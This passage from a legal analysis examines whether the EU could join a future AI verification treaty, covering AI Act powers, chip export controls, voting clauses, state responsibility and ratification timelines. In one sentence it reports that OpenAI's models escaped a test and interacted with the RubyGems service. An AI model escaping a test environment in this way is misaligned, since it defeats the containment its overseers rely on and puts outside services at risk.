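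An international inspector would want much of the same access, but the Act does not give it to foreign inspectors. The Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model on its behalf, and could in theory choose people who also work for a treaty organization. The main purpose of an international inspection is to report to the other parties, but these experts would have to keep what they learned confidential. They could tell the Commission that a model had exceeded a treaty limit, but could not simply tell the other parties.

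The Act also places these duties on the provider of a model, who may not own the data centre where the chips are, since many AI companies rent computing power. Article 92 does not oblige a cloud company that only rents out its data centre to let anyone in. It also does not provide for counting the chips there, most of which other customers may be using.

The 2026 amendments brought the EU somewhat closer to physical inspections. According to recital 33 of the amending regulation, the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises AI, needs the powers of a national market surveillance authority over the systems it is responsible for. These are mainly systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model or on one from the same corporate group. The powers include on-site inspections, within limits set by the amended Act. The AI Office can therefore inspect a company's premises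 over a chatbot of this kind, but the Act's separate rules on models still refer only to information and technical access.

Recital 31 of the same regulation refers to the Commission's "exclusive competence" over general-purpose models. This means that the Commission, rather than national authorities, supervises those models. A treaty negotiator could misread the phrase as deciding whether the EU alone may make treaties about them, which it does not. The Commission's supervisory role still helps the EU, because a national government that promised foreign inspectors access to a model would be promising access to something that the Commission supervises.

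#### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission has been able to use its powers over general-purpose models since 2 August 2026. It sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. By 1 September it had questioned more than 30 companies, a step that comes before any formal investigation, according to The Star's *EU questions dozens of companies using new AI powers* (2026). Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, said in October that the requests covered security, external evaluation and monitoring how people use the models. OpenAI and Anthropic had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office considered them insufficient, according to the Euronews report that Constantin relays.

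These are checks of documents, and they depend on what companies disclose. According to Soares, the Commission has acknowledged that OpenAI failed to file a report the Act required about an incident in May, when OpenAI's models escaped a test and interacted with RubyGems, a software distribution service. The Commission prefers to start with informal technical discussions and to use its formal powers if the discussions are not enough.

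It also has few people for anything more ambitious. The unit that evaluates models had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Euratom, by comparison, had 161 inspectors in 2014. Other countries would consider staff numbers before relying on European inspections, although these numbers do not determine legal competence.

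Under the ERTA test, the EU would probably have exclusive competence over a treaty on testing models that companies sell in the EU, because the treaty would overlap closely with Articles 91 and 92 of the AI Act. The Act has no comparable rules on entering data centres, and its new on-site inspections are for enforcing product rules. Member states could therefore still agree to let inspectors into data centres, as long as this did not interfere with the Commission's supervision of the models inside.

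### Halting a training run

The European Commission's *Article 93* allows the Commission to request that a provider restrict a model's availability on the market, withdraw it or recall it. The Commission may also request measures to reduce systemic risk if an evaluation has raised serious concern about that risk. A provider that ignores a request can face a fine. On 11 September 2026, after the incidents involving OpenAI's agents, Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier said publicly that recall was possible "in extreme cases" (Cornelißen, 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

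A recall keeps a model away from customers, but it does not stop a company from training the next one. Suppose a company in Rotterdam is halfway through a training run when the treaty organization orders it to stop. The Commission could warn the company that it might not be able to sell the finished model in the EU. That would be a strong commercial reason to stop, but the company could still finish the run and sell the model elsewhere. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares about a similar weakness: a provider can say it has shut down one model and is now using another.

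In an emergency, the July implementing regulation allows the Commission to order interim measures, including a ban on making a model available on the market, before it opens formal proceedings. It can do this only if there is a risk of serious damage and initial evidence that the provider has infringed the AI Act. A training run could break the treaty without infringing the Act, because the Act sets no maximum size for a run.

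The code of practice that accompanies the Act comes closer to requiring a halt in development. Companies that sign it agree that, at every stage of a model's life, they will continue developing it only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable. OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. But signing is voluntary and each company judges the risks itself, so the code gives no foreign authority a right to order a halt.

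EU law has almost no rules on stopping a run, so a treaty duty to stop one would affect few EU rules. The EU could argue that an order to halt a model meant for the European market would interfere with Article 93, and it might win. For other runs, member states would keep the power to accept the duty, though they would probably have to pass new laws before their officials could enforce it.

### Declaring military clusters

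The Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whether an army or a private contractor does the work. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Recital 24* justifies this by the member states' responsibility for national security and, for military uses, by the role of public international law. Under Article 2(3), the Act does not in any event affect the member states' powers over national security.

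The EU has no common rules on how many chips an army may own or what it may train on them. A treaty on these matters could not affect any such rules, so the ERTA test gives the EU no power to conclude one. Only the member states could promise to declare their military clusters, and the EU could not acquire that power by amending the AI Act.

The word "exclusively" matters more for shared buildings. If a company trains a translation system on the same cluster for a defence ministry and for commercial customers, the Act can apply to the commercial version. Verfassungsblog describes a related problem for the police and intelligence services, whose work on public security and national security is hard to separate. Under an AI treaty, the EU could therefore speak for only part of what happens on a shared cluster. The member state would have to declare the site, because other countries would learn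 little about its capacity from a declaration that left out the military part.

### Tracking exported chips

The EU's clearest power is over chip exports. The Dual-Use Regulation of 2021 controls exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Its common list includes powerful computers and some advanced chips, but whether a particular AI chip needs a licence depends on its technical specifications. National authorities issue the licences, and exporters must keep records of their sales for at least five years.

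The regulation belongs to trade policy, an exclusive EU competence. In the Werner case of 1995, the Court of Justice held that a restriction on exports remains part of trade policy even if its aims concern foreign policy and security, contrary to what governments have argued. The case arose because Germany had refused to let a company export an industrial furnace to Libya. Germany could still refuse the licence under EU law, because the EU's rules contained an exception for public security.

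The current regulation similarly allows some national measures. In 2023 the Netherlands introduced its own licence requirement for some advanced chip-making machines that were not on the EU list, using an article that allows this on grounds of public security. A member state might likewise control a type of AI chip before the rest of the EU did, but that would not give it a general power to negotiate a treaty on chip exports.

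The EU could therefore accept the duty to track exported chips without its member states. Even if only states could join the treaty, the member states would need the EU's authorization to accept this part of it, as they did for the Arms Trade Treaty. But the EU could not yet carry out the duty. A licence normally records the sale and the intended user, while a tracking system would have to follow the chip to its next owner. Most shipments between EU countries need no licence, so a chip could move from Dublin to Warsaw several times without appearing in the export records. Importing countries outside the EU would also have to report what happened to the chip after it arrived, and no EU regulation can make them do that.

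### What new EU legislation could add

Most of the gaps exist because the AI Act regulates models that reach the EU market, while a verification treaty would also need to cover chips, buildings and unreleased models. The EU could close some of them with a law requiring data centre operators to report their AI chips and admit inspectors named by the treaty organization. The same law could extend the notice requirement for large training runs to every such run on EU territory and let the Commission suspend a run. Once such rules were in force, the ERTA test would probably give the EU exclusive competence over a treaty on the same subjects.

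The obvious legal basis for an inspection law is Article 114, the internal market power behind most of the AI Act, but it does not let the EU regulate whatever it considers dangerous. In 2000 the Court of Justice annulled a directive banning most tobacco advertising because the ban did too little to remove obstacles to trade or distortions of competition. An inspection law would face the same objection if its real purpose were international security. The EU could answer that companies would otherwise move their chips to the member state with the weakest rules, especially if only some member states had already passed inspection laws.

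A power to halt training has a partial precedent in financial law. In 2014 the Court upheld a regulation that lets the EU's securities regulator ban short selling (betting that a share price will fall) when the practice threatens market stability. The United Kingdom had argued that Article 114 could not support a power to give orders directly to traders. The judgment suggests that an EU body could also order a company to suspend a training run, if the law set precise enough conditions for doing so.

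EU law already makes companies in the fishing industry admit foreign inspectors. The EU belongs to the organization that manages fishing in the north-west Atlantic, and a 2019 regulation requires EU vessels there to let other members' inspectors board. This shows that the EU can promise foreign inspections of private property and then impose them on companies by its own law. The comparison with AI has limits, because the founding treaties give the EU exclusive competence over conserving fish stocks, and the vessels are on the high seas. A data centre stands on a member state's territory, and if its owner refused entry, the inspectors would need the national police.

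New legislation could not extend the EU's power to military clusters. Article 352 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets the EU act where no other article gives it the necessary power, but every member government must agree, and the EU cannot use it for foreign and security policy aims. There is also little sign that the Commission wants a new law on civilian AI. Soares reports that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slower AI development, a Commission spokesperson said the EU already had "everything in place" to enforce security safeguards. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the AI Act, told Soares that Europe needed clearer rules as well as more resources for the AI Office.

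### Competence for each treaty separately

The EU has exclusive competence over the Council of Europe's AI convention. But in recital 8 of its April 2026 decision on the convention, the Council of the EU wrote that the division of powers for any future agreement on AI, in the Council of Europe or elsewhere, should depend on "the specific features of each such instrument". The Council of the EU also considered it "of the utmost importance" that the EU and its member states could both continue to play a direct and active role.

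A recital does not bind the Court of Justice, and the first of these statements adds little to the Court's case law, which already requires a detailed comparison between each treaty and EU law. The statement matters mostly for political reasons, because governments that let the EU join the AI convention alone used it to record that they had not agreed to do the same next time. The second statement points towards joint membership, subject to the founding treaties. The Council could not use this second statement to give member states a role in a treaty over which the EU had exclusive competence, unless the EU authorized them to join.

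Under this approach, whether the EU could join the illustrative treaty alone depends on what the text covers. If negotiators kept only the reports and tests for models on the EU market and the tracking of chip exports, the EU would have a good case for joining alone. If they added the register of data centres and entry to those sites, the treaty would cover areas of shared competence, and the Council could choose whether the EU joined alone or with the member states. If they also added the military declarations, the member states would have to join too, since a duty of that importance would hardly be incidental. Putting the military duty in a separate text would avoid this, but only if the other countries accepted the split.

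Recital 8 also covers amendments to the AI convention. If the parties added inspections to the existing text instead of negotiating a new treaty, the EU could not rely on the exclusive competence it claimed in 2026. EU lawyers would have to compare the new duties with EU law at the time on data centres and unreleased models, and member governments could argue again that they should join.

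## Whether other countries would accept the EU as a party

EU law can allow the EU to join an AI treaty, but it cannot make other countries admit the EU. The countries negotiating the treaty write its final clauses, which set out who can join. If they work by consensus, any one of them can keep organizations out, as China did with the Arms Trade Treaty. Governments have usually objected to extra votes for Europe or to Europeans inspecting themselves. They also want to know who would be responsible if a European country broke the rules.

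### The standard clause

The 2006 UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities has a typical regional organization clause. Under Article 44, an organization can join if it consists of states from one region that have "transferred competence" to it over matters the convention governs. An organization that only coordinates its members' policies or advises them does not qualify, because its members have kept the power to decide. The transfer need not cover the whole treaty. When the EU joined in December 2010, it had power over only some of the convention's subjects, which it listed in a declaration of competence.

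The clause also stops an organization from adding to its members' influence. As under the Stockholm Convention, the organization has one vote for each member state that is a party, and it cannot vote if any of them does. All 27 EU countries are parties, so they and the EU have 27 votes in total, whether the EU or the countries cast them. The EU's own ratification did not count towards the 20 that the convention needed to enter into force.

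This formula suits the third view, under which the EU and its member states join together, but not the fourth, under which the EU joins alone. It counts only member states that are parties, so an organization that joins without any of them has no votes. The Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind readers uses the same formula, and the EU, which joined it alone, has no votes there. That has mattered little because the parties nearly always decide by consensus. It would matter much more in a treaty whose parties voted on where to send inspectors. To join such a treaty alone and still vote, the EU would need a more unusual clause that gave it votes on behalf of member states that had not joined.

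### Other regional organizations

A general clause is open to any organization that passes the test, so negotiators also have to consider who else might use it.

The African Union would not qualify at present. It has 55 members and adopted a continental AI strategy in 2024, but its members have not given it the power to make binding AI law. The Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) would not qualify either. Its charter lets it make agreements with other countries, but it decides by consensus, its guide to AI governance is voluntary, and its members join its trade agreements as individual parties.

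The Eurasian Economic Union (Russia, Belarus, Kazakhstan, Armenia and Kyrgyzstan) comes closer. Its commission makes binding decisions on customs duties and product standards, and its founding treaty lets it conclude international agreements. It could therefore claim a part in a treaty that dealt with trade in AI chips, though not in rules on training runs or access to data centres. Russia would gain no votes from this under the standard clause, but it would gain a second delegation to speak for its interests, which some Western governments might dislike.

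The EU's attempt to improve its standing at the UN General Assembly shows how much equal treatment can matter. In September 2010 the Assembly voted 76 to 71 to postpone a resolution that would have given EU representatives more rights to speak. African and Caribbean governments were among those that wanted more time. The Assembly passed a revised text in May 2011 by 180 votes to none, with two abstentions. Many governments that had resisted the first version accepted this one, which let the EU speak more often but gave it no vote, and which recognized that other regional organizations could ask for similar rights.

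### Who could join under published drafts

Researchers have drafted AI treaties that give some idea of where negotiators might start. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains one of the most detailed drafts. It comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that wants governments to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The draft would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require parties to put all but small groups of AI chips into monitored buildings.

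The draft begins with "The States concluding this Agreement" and has no clause for regional organizations. A party may withdraw if events endanger the supreme interests of "its country", a phrase familiar from weapons treaties. This is weak evidence that the EU would be unwelcome, because the text is an illustration that its authors expect governments to renegotiate.

The distribution of power in the draft is a bigger problem for the EU than the word "States". An Executive Council, at first only the United States and China, approves surprise inspections and sets policy, and each member has a veto. The council can also amend the agreement by consensus, without ratification by the other parties, who may only recommend changes. The EU's 27 votes would therefore matter very little compared with a council seat. The council can add members, but Scher and colleagues deliberately do not specify which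 countries. Because France is a permanent member of the UN Security Council, governments used to dealing with states might see it as a more natural candidate than the EU.

Some of the draft's details would also work differently if the EU were the only European party. The draft allows at most 20 surprise inspections a year in each party's territory. Inspectors could therefore make up to 540 a year in the EU if all 27 member states joined, but only 20 if the EU joined alone. The United States and China would hardly accept the lower figure without some adjustment. The draft also requires "the nation in which the site is present" to admit inspectors within 24 hours, but in an EU-only arrangement that nation would not be a party.

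The commentary on the draft considers one participant that is not a party, Taiwan, which makes most of the world's advanced AI chips. Taiwan does not belong to the Non-Proliferation Treaty but accepts IAEA inspections under an arrangement with the United States and the IAEA, and Scher and colleagues suggest something similar for AI. The EU's position is very different, since nobody disputes its members' statehood, but the example supports the first view's claim that a body can take on inspection duties without joining the main treaty.

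An earlier draft, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023), proposes a worldwide moratorium on dangerous AI development. It borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention, which only states can join. Drafters who start from those treaties can easily copy their final clauses without deciding whether the EU should be able to join, so the EU would probably have to ask for a change.

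### The Soviet objection to Euratom

The longest argument over whether to trust a European inspectorate took place during negotiations on the Non-Proliferation Treaty. In August 1965 the United States proposed that parties help to apply the safeguards of the IAEA "or equivalent international safeguards", a phrase meant to cover Euratom.

The Soviet Union would not accept inspections by Euratom alone. Apart from France, which had its own bomb, Euratom's members were American allies without nuclear weapons, including West Germany, whose nuclear ambitions worried Moscow most. The Soviet government argued that if only Euratom inspected German plants, the West would be inspecting itself. It wanted the IAEA, where it had a seat on the Board of Governors, to inspect them.

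Euratom's members had their own objections to IAEA inspectors. West German companies feared that inspectors from the Soviet bloc would steal industrial secrets. Governments worried that IAEA inspections in five member countries, but not in France, would split the common nuclear market. They had also built a working inspectorate and did not want a global treaty to abolish it.

In early 1967 the United States proposed a compromise that gave Euratom three years to reach an agreement with the IAEA, after which IAEA safeguards would apply even without one. The Europeans called this the guillotine clause and rejected it because the IAEA could just wait for the deadline. That August the United States and the Soviet Union presented identical drafts of the treaty with the article on safeguards left blank.

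In December, President Lyndon Johnson offered to open American civil nuclear plants to IAEA inspection, and Britain made a similar offer. These offers weakened the Europeans' complaint that inspections would burden only their own industry.

On 18 January 1968, the two powers filled in the article they had left blank, using the phrase "together with other States", which allowed for Euratom without naming it. The American delegation said it understood the text to require safeguards that all parties could trust, so the IAEA had to be able to satisfy itself that nobody was diverting material. Under this reading, the IAEA could make an agreement with another international organization to which the states belonged. It should use that organization's records and inspections to avoid duplicating work, as long as it could still reach its own conclusion.

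This met each side's main need by giving the Soviet Union an outside check on West Germany and keeping Euratom between European companies and the IAEA. It also helped that the treaty did not mention Euratom, because the Soviet Union did not have to recognize a Western organization by signing it. The Soviet Union did not establish official relations with the European Community until 1988. Negotiators left the harder question, how much the IAEA would check for itself, to the later safeguards agreement.

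An AI treaty could use the same solution if China or the United States accused Europe of inspecting itself. But two conditions that made the bargain possible in 1968 may be missing for AI. The IAEA already had inspectors and a safeguards system, so both sides knew what an outside check would involve. The Soviet Union also badly wanted West Germany in the treaty, which gave the Europeans leverage.

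Europe's leverage over AI is probably smaller, because most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. Its greatest source of leverage is ASML, a Dutch company that is the only maker of the machines used to print the most advanced chips. A treaty that tracked chip production would need Dutch cooperation, and the Dutch government could demand a role for the EU in return, though it might prefer to ask for something else.

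### Twenty-seven votes, one or none

Other countries have accepted the EU as a party to the Council of Europe's AI convention but have not agreed how many votes it should have.

A December 2023 draft of the convention put the standard voting formula in square brackets to show that it was not yet agreed. The Council of Europe's secretariat had proposed this wording. The formula would have worked if the EU's member states had joined too, but the EU has since joined alone and would have had no votes under it.

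The final text of the convention has no rule on votes. Article 23 requires the Conference of the Parties to adopt its rules of procedure by consensus within 12 months of the convention entering into force. Negotiators in effect postponed the argument over votes to a meeting where any party, including the EU, could block the rules.

In recital 6 of its April 2026 decision, the Council of the EU says the EU will first try to get 27 votes, one for each member state. If it fails despite its "best efforts", the Commission should propose letting the member states join alongside it. The stated purpose is for the EU's votes to reflect its weight in the Council of Europe, where its members hold 27 of the 46 seats, or 59%.

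Suppose all 21 signatories of October 2026, as listed in the Dutch treaty database, became parties. One of them is the EU and the other 20 are states, so the result depends heavily on the rule:

| Voting rule | EU votes | All votes | EU share |
|---|---|---|---|
| One vote for each EU member state | 27 | 47 | 57% |
| One vote for each party | 1 | 21 | 5% |
| One vote for each EU member state that is a party | 0 | 20 | 0% |

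The EU dislikes the options in the second and third rows because a single vote would give its 450 million people the same say as Andorra. But the first row would let the EU win any simple majority vote even if the United Kingdom, Canada, Japan and the other 17 states all voted against it. Under a two-thirds rule, a decision would need 32 of the 47 votes, so the EU could block any decision alone and would need only five more votes to pass one.

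The imbalance would be greatest at the start. If the convention entered into force with the minimum of five parties, the EU would have 27 of 31 votes, or 87%. Each of the other four parties could refuse this. According to the Council of Europe's *Draft Meeting Report* (2026), Moldova, Canada and Israel told a meeting in April 2026 that they were trying to speed up ratification. They could therefore be among the first to decide. Moldova has a reason to be helpful because it is a candidate for EU membership, but Canada and Israel have less to gain from a conference that the EU could control.

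The EU's member states could respond to a refusal by joining the convention individually. Article 30 opens it to every member of the Council of Europe, which includes all 27 EU countries, and the other parties cannot keep them out. If Canada rejected 27 votes for the EU, it could face 27 more parties with one vote each, and possibly a 28th vote if the EU kept its own. Other countries therefore have little to gain from insisting on a single EU vote, although the threat depends on the member states actually ratifying.

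They could offer a compromise in which the conference would need consensus, or a majority of both votes and parties, to make recommendations on how to interpret the convention. The stakes are fairly low in any case, because an amendment takes effect only when every party has accepted it. EU governments also have influence through other bodies, such as the Council of Europe committee that looks after the convention. Six of the nine members of the bureau it elected in April 2026 come from EU countries, including the Spanish chair.

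#### France, Portugal and the Commission

The EU has not fully agreed internally on what to do if it fails to get the votes. When governments approved the EU's signature in August 2024, three statements went into the minutes, which the Council of the European Union published.

France wanted the Commission held to both steps, first seeking 27 votes and then, if that failed, proposing that member states join. If neither happened, France would consider that nobody was properly defending the EU's interests, and it would examine "all appropriate steps forward". It did not specify those steps, which might include a court case or an attempt to join the convention by itself, though EU law would be an obstacle to joining alone. France also wanted enough time to negotiate common positions, and it expected the Commission to present them faithfully. Portugal, which had objected to the EU's claim of exclusive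 competence, also considered the 27 votes very important.

The Commission promised only to "strive" for 27 votes and, if it failed, to "consider other appropriate courses of action" in the EU's interest. It did not commit to proposing that member states join, and it insisted that the Council's text could not limit its right to decide what to propose.

That reservation follows a recent court case. In 2019 the EU joined a treaty protecting product names linked to their place of origin, an area of exclusive EU competence. The treaty gives an organization only the votes of its member states that are parties, so the Council authorized any interested member state to join alongside the EU. The Commission challenged the authorization, and in November 2022 the Court of Justice annulled it because the Council had acted without a Commission proposal. The Council therefore needs a Commission proposal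 to carry out the second step of its plan for the AI convention, and recital 6 cannot compel the Commission to make one.

The dispute would be easier to settle for a global treaty. If all 193 UN members took part, the EU's 27 votes would be 14% of the total, the same share its members would have if they joined separately. Other governments would have little reason to fear that share, although they might still object to giving 27 votes to one party whose members had made no commitments themselves.

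### Who answers if a country refuses inspectors

Other countries will also want to know whom they can hold responsible. The most detailed general rules are the articles on the responsibility of international organizations, which the International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, completed in 2011. They are not a treaty, and the Commission acknowledged that several rest on limited practice. Under Article 4, an organization is responsible for conduct that counts as its own under international law and breaches one of its obligations.

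Suppose an AI treaty requires access within 24 hours, and Finnish police turn inspectors away from a commercial data centre outside Helsinki.

If only states have joined the treaty, Finland is responsible for the refusal because the police are part of the Finnish state. Finland cannot excuse itself by citing EU law, which does not bind the other parties. The EU has no obligations to those parties under the treaty, even if an EU law on business secrets led to the refusal.

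If only the EU has joined the treaty, it is less clear whether the EU is responsible when Finnish police turn inspectors away, because the police take their orders from the Finnish government. The EU has argued in trade disputes that national authorities act as its organs when they carry out EU law, and a World Trade Organization panel accepted this in 2005. But police are not carrying out EU law when they turn away inspectors whom it requires them to admit. Negotiators could avoid this problem by having the EU promise to ensure access, so that it would break its promise if the inspectors did not get in, whoever had stopped them.

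Finland would normally have no responsibility to the other parties in that case. The International Tribunal for the Law of the Sea took a similar approach in a 2015 advisory opinion on fishing. It found that when an organization with exclusive competence makes an agreement on access to another country's waters, only the organization is liable for breaking it. Article 62 of the 2011 articles makes an exception if a member state accepted responsibility or led the injured party to rely on its responsibility, but that responsibility is presumed to be subsidiary. A cautious government could therefore ask each EU country with large data centres for a written guarantee.

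If both the EU and a member state have joined, the complaining country can usually seek a remedy from either. Article 48 allows it to hold an organization and a state responsible for the same breach. The Court of Justice ruled similarly in 1994 on an aid agreement with African, Caribbean and Pacific countries, holding that the Community and its member states were jointly liable to those countries unless the agreement provided otherwise. A treaty that limits each party to duties within its own powers would exclude this joint liability.

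| Parties to the treaty | Responsible for the refusal | Weak point for other countries |
|---|---|---|
| States only | Finland | No claim against the EU if its law caused the problem |
| EU only | The EU, if it promised to ensure access | No claim against Finland without a guarantee |
| Both | Finland, the EU or both | Each may argue that the duty belonged to the other |

One practical advantage of EU-only membership is that pressure on the EU affects all 27 countries, which would give the other 26 a reason to press Finland to end its refusal. They might also resent bearing the consequences of that refusal.

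Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, a country accused of a violation must acknowledge the complaint within 36 hours and explain itself within five days. The Executive Council can then call for sanctions, require a party to give up AI hardware or, as a last resort, recommend "Protective Actions", which may include military strikes on data centres. Parties agree in advance not to treat justified strikes as acts of aggression. If only the EU had joined, Finland would not have made that promise, even though a data centre on its territory could be struck. Both Finland and the other parties would therefore have strong reasons to want Finland to sign such a treaty itself.

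### What the United States and China have said

Neither of the two leading AI powers has proposed a binding treaty with inspections, so neither has had to decide whether the EU could join one.

In September 2025, Michael Kratsios, President Trump's science and technology adviser, told the UN Security Council that the United States totally rejected efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control over AI. He repeated the administration's opposition to global AI governance at a summit in New Delhi in February 2026. The day before Kratsios spoke at the UN, Trump had promised the General Assembly an "AI verification system", but he meant a system that would use AI to help enforce the ban on biological weapons.

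China has been more favourable to international institutions. In July 2025 Premier Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organization, and China suggested Shanghai as its headquarters. The action plan China published at the same time supported a central role for the UN and emphasized sharing technology with poorer countries. It did not propose letting foreign inspectors into Chinese data centres.

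Past practice offers some guidance on the EU's place, which none of these statements settles. China signed the declaration of the Paris AI summit in February 2025 alongside the EU and the African Union's Commission, while the United States did not sign. China and the United States both belong to the World Trade Organization, of which the EU is a member, and to the convention on protecting nuclear material, to which Euratom is a party. The United States also signed the AI convention, which names the EU. Neither country seems to object to European organizations on principle, though either might block the EU to gain something unrelated, as China tried to do over the Arms Trade Treaty.

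Whether other countries accept the EU as a party could depend as much on the order of negotiations as on their opinion of the EU. Scher and colleagues describe a possible path that begins with measures between the United States and China and later brings in other countries. Those two governments would then write the first text, and since neither needs a clause allowing regional organizations to join, the EU would have to ask them to add one.

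## How long joining takes and who can stop it

A limit on AI training can go out of date while Europe is still joining the treaty that sets it. Suppose a treaty requires companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ calculations, and better methods halve the computing power needed for a given ability every eight months. The EU took 20 months to ratify the Council of Europe's AI convention after signing it. In that time, a model that first needed just over 10²⁶ calculations would come to need only about 1.8 × 10²⁵, and its developer would no longer have to report the run. The Additional Protocol on nuclear inspections took 67 months from signature to entry into force, and after that long the same model would need about 3 × 10²³ calculations.

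How quickly Europe could join depends partly on who joins. Some forms of membership need only the Council and the European Parliament to agree, while others need 27 national ratifications. Any institution or country whose consent is required can block that form of membership.

### The steps in Article 218

If the EU joined an AI treaty, alone or with its member states, it would follow Article 218 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020). First, the Commission recommends talks. If the treaty is mainly about foreign and security policy, the High Representative, the EU's chief diplomat, makes the recommendation instead. The Council then decides whether to authorize the talks and appoints the negotiator. It can also give the negotiator instructions and set up a committee for the negotiator to consult.

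In *The non-ratification of mixed agreements*, Van der Loo and Wessel (2017) advise governments to raise objections at this stage or during the talks, because other countries may not reopen a text they have already approved. A government that does not want inspectors near its military data centres should therefore object before the Commission has a mandate to offer access.

Parliament does not vote on the mandate, but the negotiator must keep it informed throughout. When the text is ready, the negotiators initial it. Initialing confirms the wording but does not bind anyone. The Council then authorizes signature.

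Parliament's consent comes next. Article 218 requires it for treaties that cover fields where Parliament passes laws by the ordinary procedure, set up institutions for cooperation, or have important budgetary implications. An AI treaty with inspectors could meet all three conditions. Parliament can accept or reject the text but cannot amend it. In an urgent case, Parliament and the Council can agree on a deadline for consent.

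The European Parliament sometimes refuses to approve an agreement. In February 2010 it rejected one that gave American investigators access to European bank transfer records, and a revised version took effect that August. In 2012 it rejected an agreement on counterfeit goods, which the EU never joined. An AI treaty that let foreign inspectors see customers' data could meet similar resistance.

After Parliament consents, the Council makes the final decision to conclude the treaty. At that point it can also let the Commission accept some later changes on the EU's behalf, if the treaty has a simplified procedure for making them. With this authority, the Commission could accept a lower reporting threshold as training costs fall, without a new round of approvals. If the member states were also parties, each might need its own national rule for accepting the change, unless the treaty made it automatically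 binding on all parties.

### Majority or unanimity

The Council normally decides by qualified majority at every step. It must be unanimous if EU legislation on the same subject would require unanimity, and for a few types of treaty, such as association agreements, which create close long-term ties with another country. EU Monitor's *International agreement* adds agreements on foreign and security policy to the list. Van der Loo and Wessel note that the Council must also be unanimous to depart from the Commission's proposal.

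The legal basis of an AI treaty would determine how easily governments could block it. Blocking a treaty based on the EU's internal market powers would take at least four governments, while a single government could block one that fell under foreign and security policy. A treaty exclusively about foreign and security policy would also not need the European Parliament's consent.

Euratom's procedure is simpler because Article 101 of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty establishing the European Atomic Energy Community* gives Parliament no role. According to Hansard (1998), the Council approved the Additional Protocol and two parallel protocols on 8 June 1998, more than three months before signature. The long wait came after signature, so removing Parliament's vote would not necessarily speed up the process much for a treaty that needs 27 national ratifications.

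### Who signs for the EU

The Council and the Commission have also argued over who arranges the signature. The Council used to choose the signatory, usually the ambassador of the country holding its rotating presidency. In 2021 it arranged for Portugal's ambassador to sign a fisheries protocol with Gabon. The Commission had proposed to choose the signatory itself, and it took the Council to court.

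The Court of Justice ruled for the Commission in April 2024, in Case C-551/21. Milek (2024), in *Division of competences between the Council and the Commission in the signing*, explains that authorizing a signature is a political decision for the Council, while naming the signatory is part of representing the EU abroad, which is the Commission's job outside foreign and security policy. The Court annulled the Portuguese ambassador's appointment as signatory but preserved its effects, so the ruling did not endanger the protocol.

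The judgment also requires the Commission to arrange the signing "within the shortest possible time" once the Council has authorized it, according to the Council of the EU's *Case-law of the Court of Justice of the European Union* (2024). If circumstances change fundamentally in the meantime, the Commission must consult the Council again. A technical advance that made an AI treaty's main limit useless might count as such a change, which would give governments a chance to reconsider before the EU signed.

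### How long past agreements took

The times below run from signature, some until the EU or its member states ratified and others until the agreement took effect.

| Agreement | Who joined for Europe | Signature | End point | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris climate agreement | EU and member states | April 2016 | EU ratified, October 2016 | Under 6 months |
| Arms Trade Treaty | Member states | June 2013 | 17 member states ratified, April 2014 | 10 months |
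| AI convention | EU alone | September 2024 | EU ratified, May 2026 | 20 months |
| Marrakesh Treaty | EU alone | April 2014 | EU ratified, October 2018 | 53 months |
| Safeguards agreement | Euratom and seven states | April 1973 | In force, February 1977 | 46 months |
| EU-South Korea trade agreement | EU and member states | October 2010 | In force, December 2015 | 62 months |
| Additional Protocol | Euratom and 13 states | September 1998 | In force, April 2004 | 67 months |

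The AI convention's 20 months is the time one party took to ratify, so it cannot be compared directly with the times for the two nuclear agreements. The convention was still not in force in late October 2026, more than 25 months after the EU signed it.

The EU did not consistently ratify treaties faster when it joined alone. It took more than four years to ratify the Marrakesh Treaty on books for blind readers, partly because governments disputed its competence until the Court ruled in 2017. It ratified the Paris Agreement in under six months because governments wanted that treaty in force before a climate summit in November 2016. According to Van der Loo and Wessel, only seven member states deposited their ratifications with the EU's, and the others followed later. This was possible because the agreement's final clauses did not require every European country to ratify before it took effect.

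The two nuclear agreements did need every signatory. The IAEA records that the Additional Protocol could enter into force only after Euratom and all the signatory states had given notice that they had met their own requirements. *Protocol Additional to the Agreement between the Republic of Austria* (2004), from Ireland's Department of Foreign Affairs, shows that Ireland gave notice on 3 December 2003. Euratom gave notice on 30 April 2004 and the protocol took effect that day, almost five months after Ireland's notice.

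Another problem with the safeguards agreement was that five of its seven states ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty only in May 1975, two years after they signed the agreement to implement the treaty's inspections. Supporters of the first view would face the same sequence with an AI treaty and its inspection agreement. They could save time by having parliaments approve both texts together.

Countries that join the EU later can add further delay. Verdragenbank, the Dutch treaty database, shows that the Additional Protocol took effect for Estonia in December 2005, but for the Czech Republic only in October 2009, more than five years after both had joined the EU. An AI company could exploit such a gap by moving its chips to the country that had not yet accepted inspections.

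Agreements between the EU and a single partner are particularly prone to delay, because all the member states usually have to ratify them and the EU normally waits until they have. A customs agreement with San Marino, signed in 1991, took effect in 2002. A global AI treaty would probably not work this way, but a separate inspection agreement between Europe and the treaty organization might.

### Refusals in the Netherlands, Belgium and Cyprus

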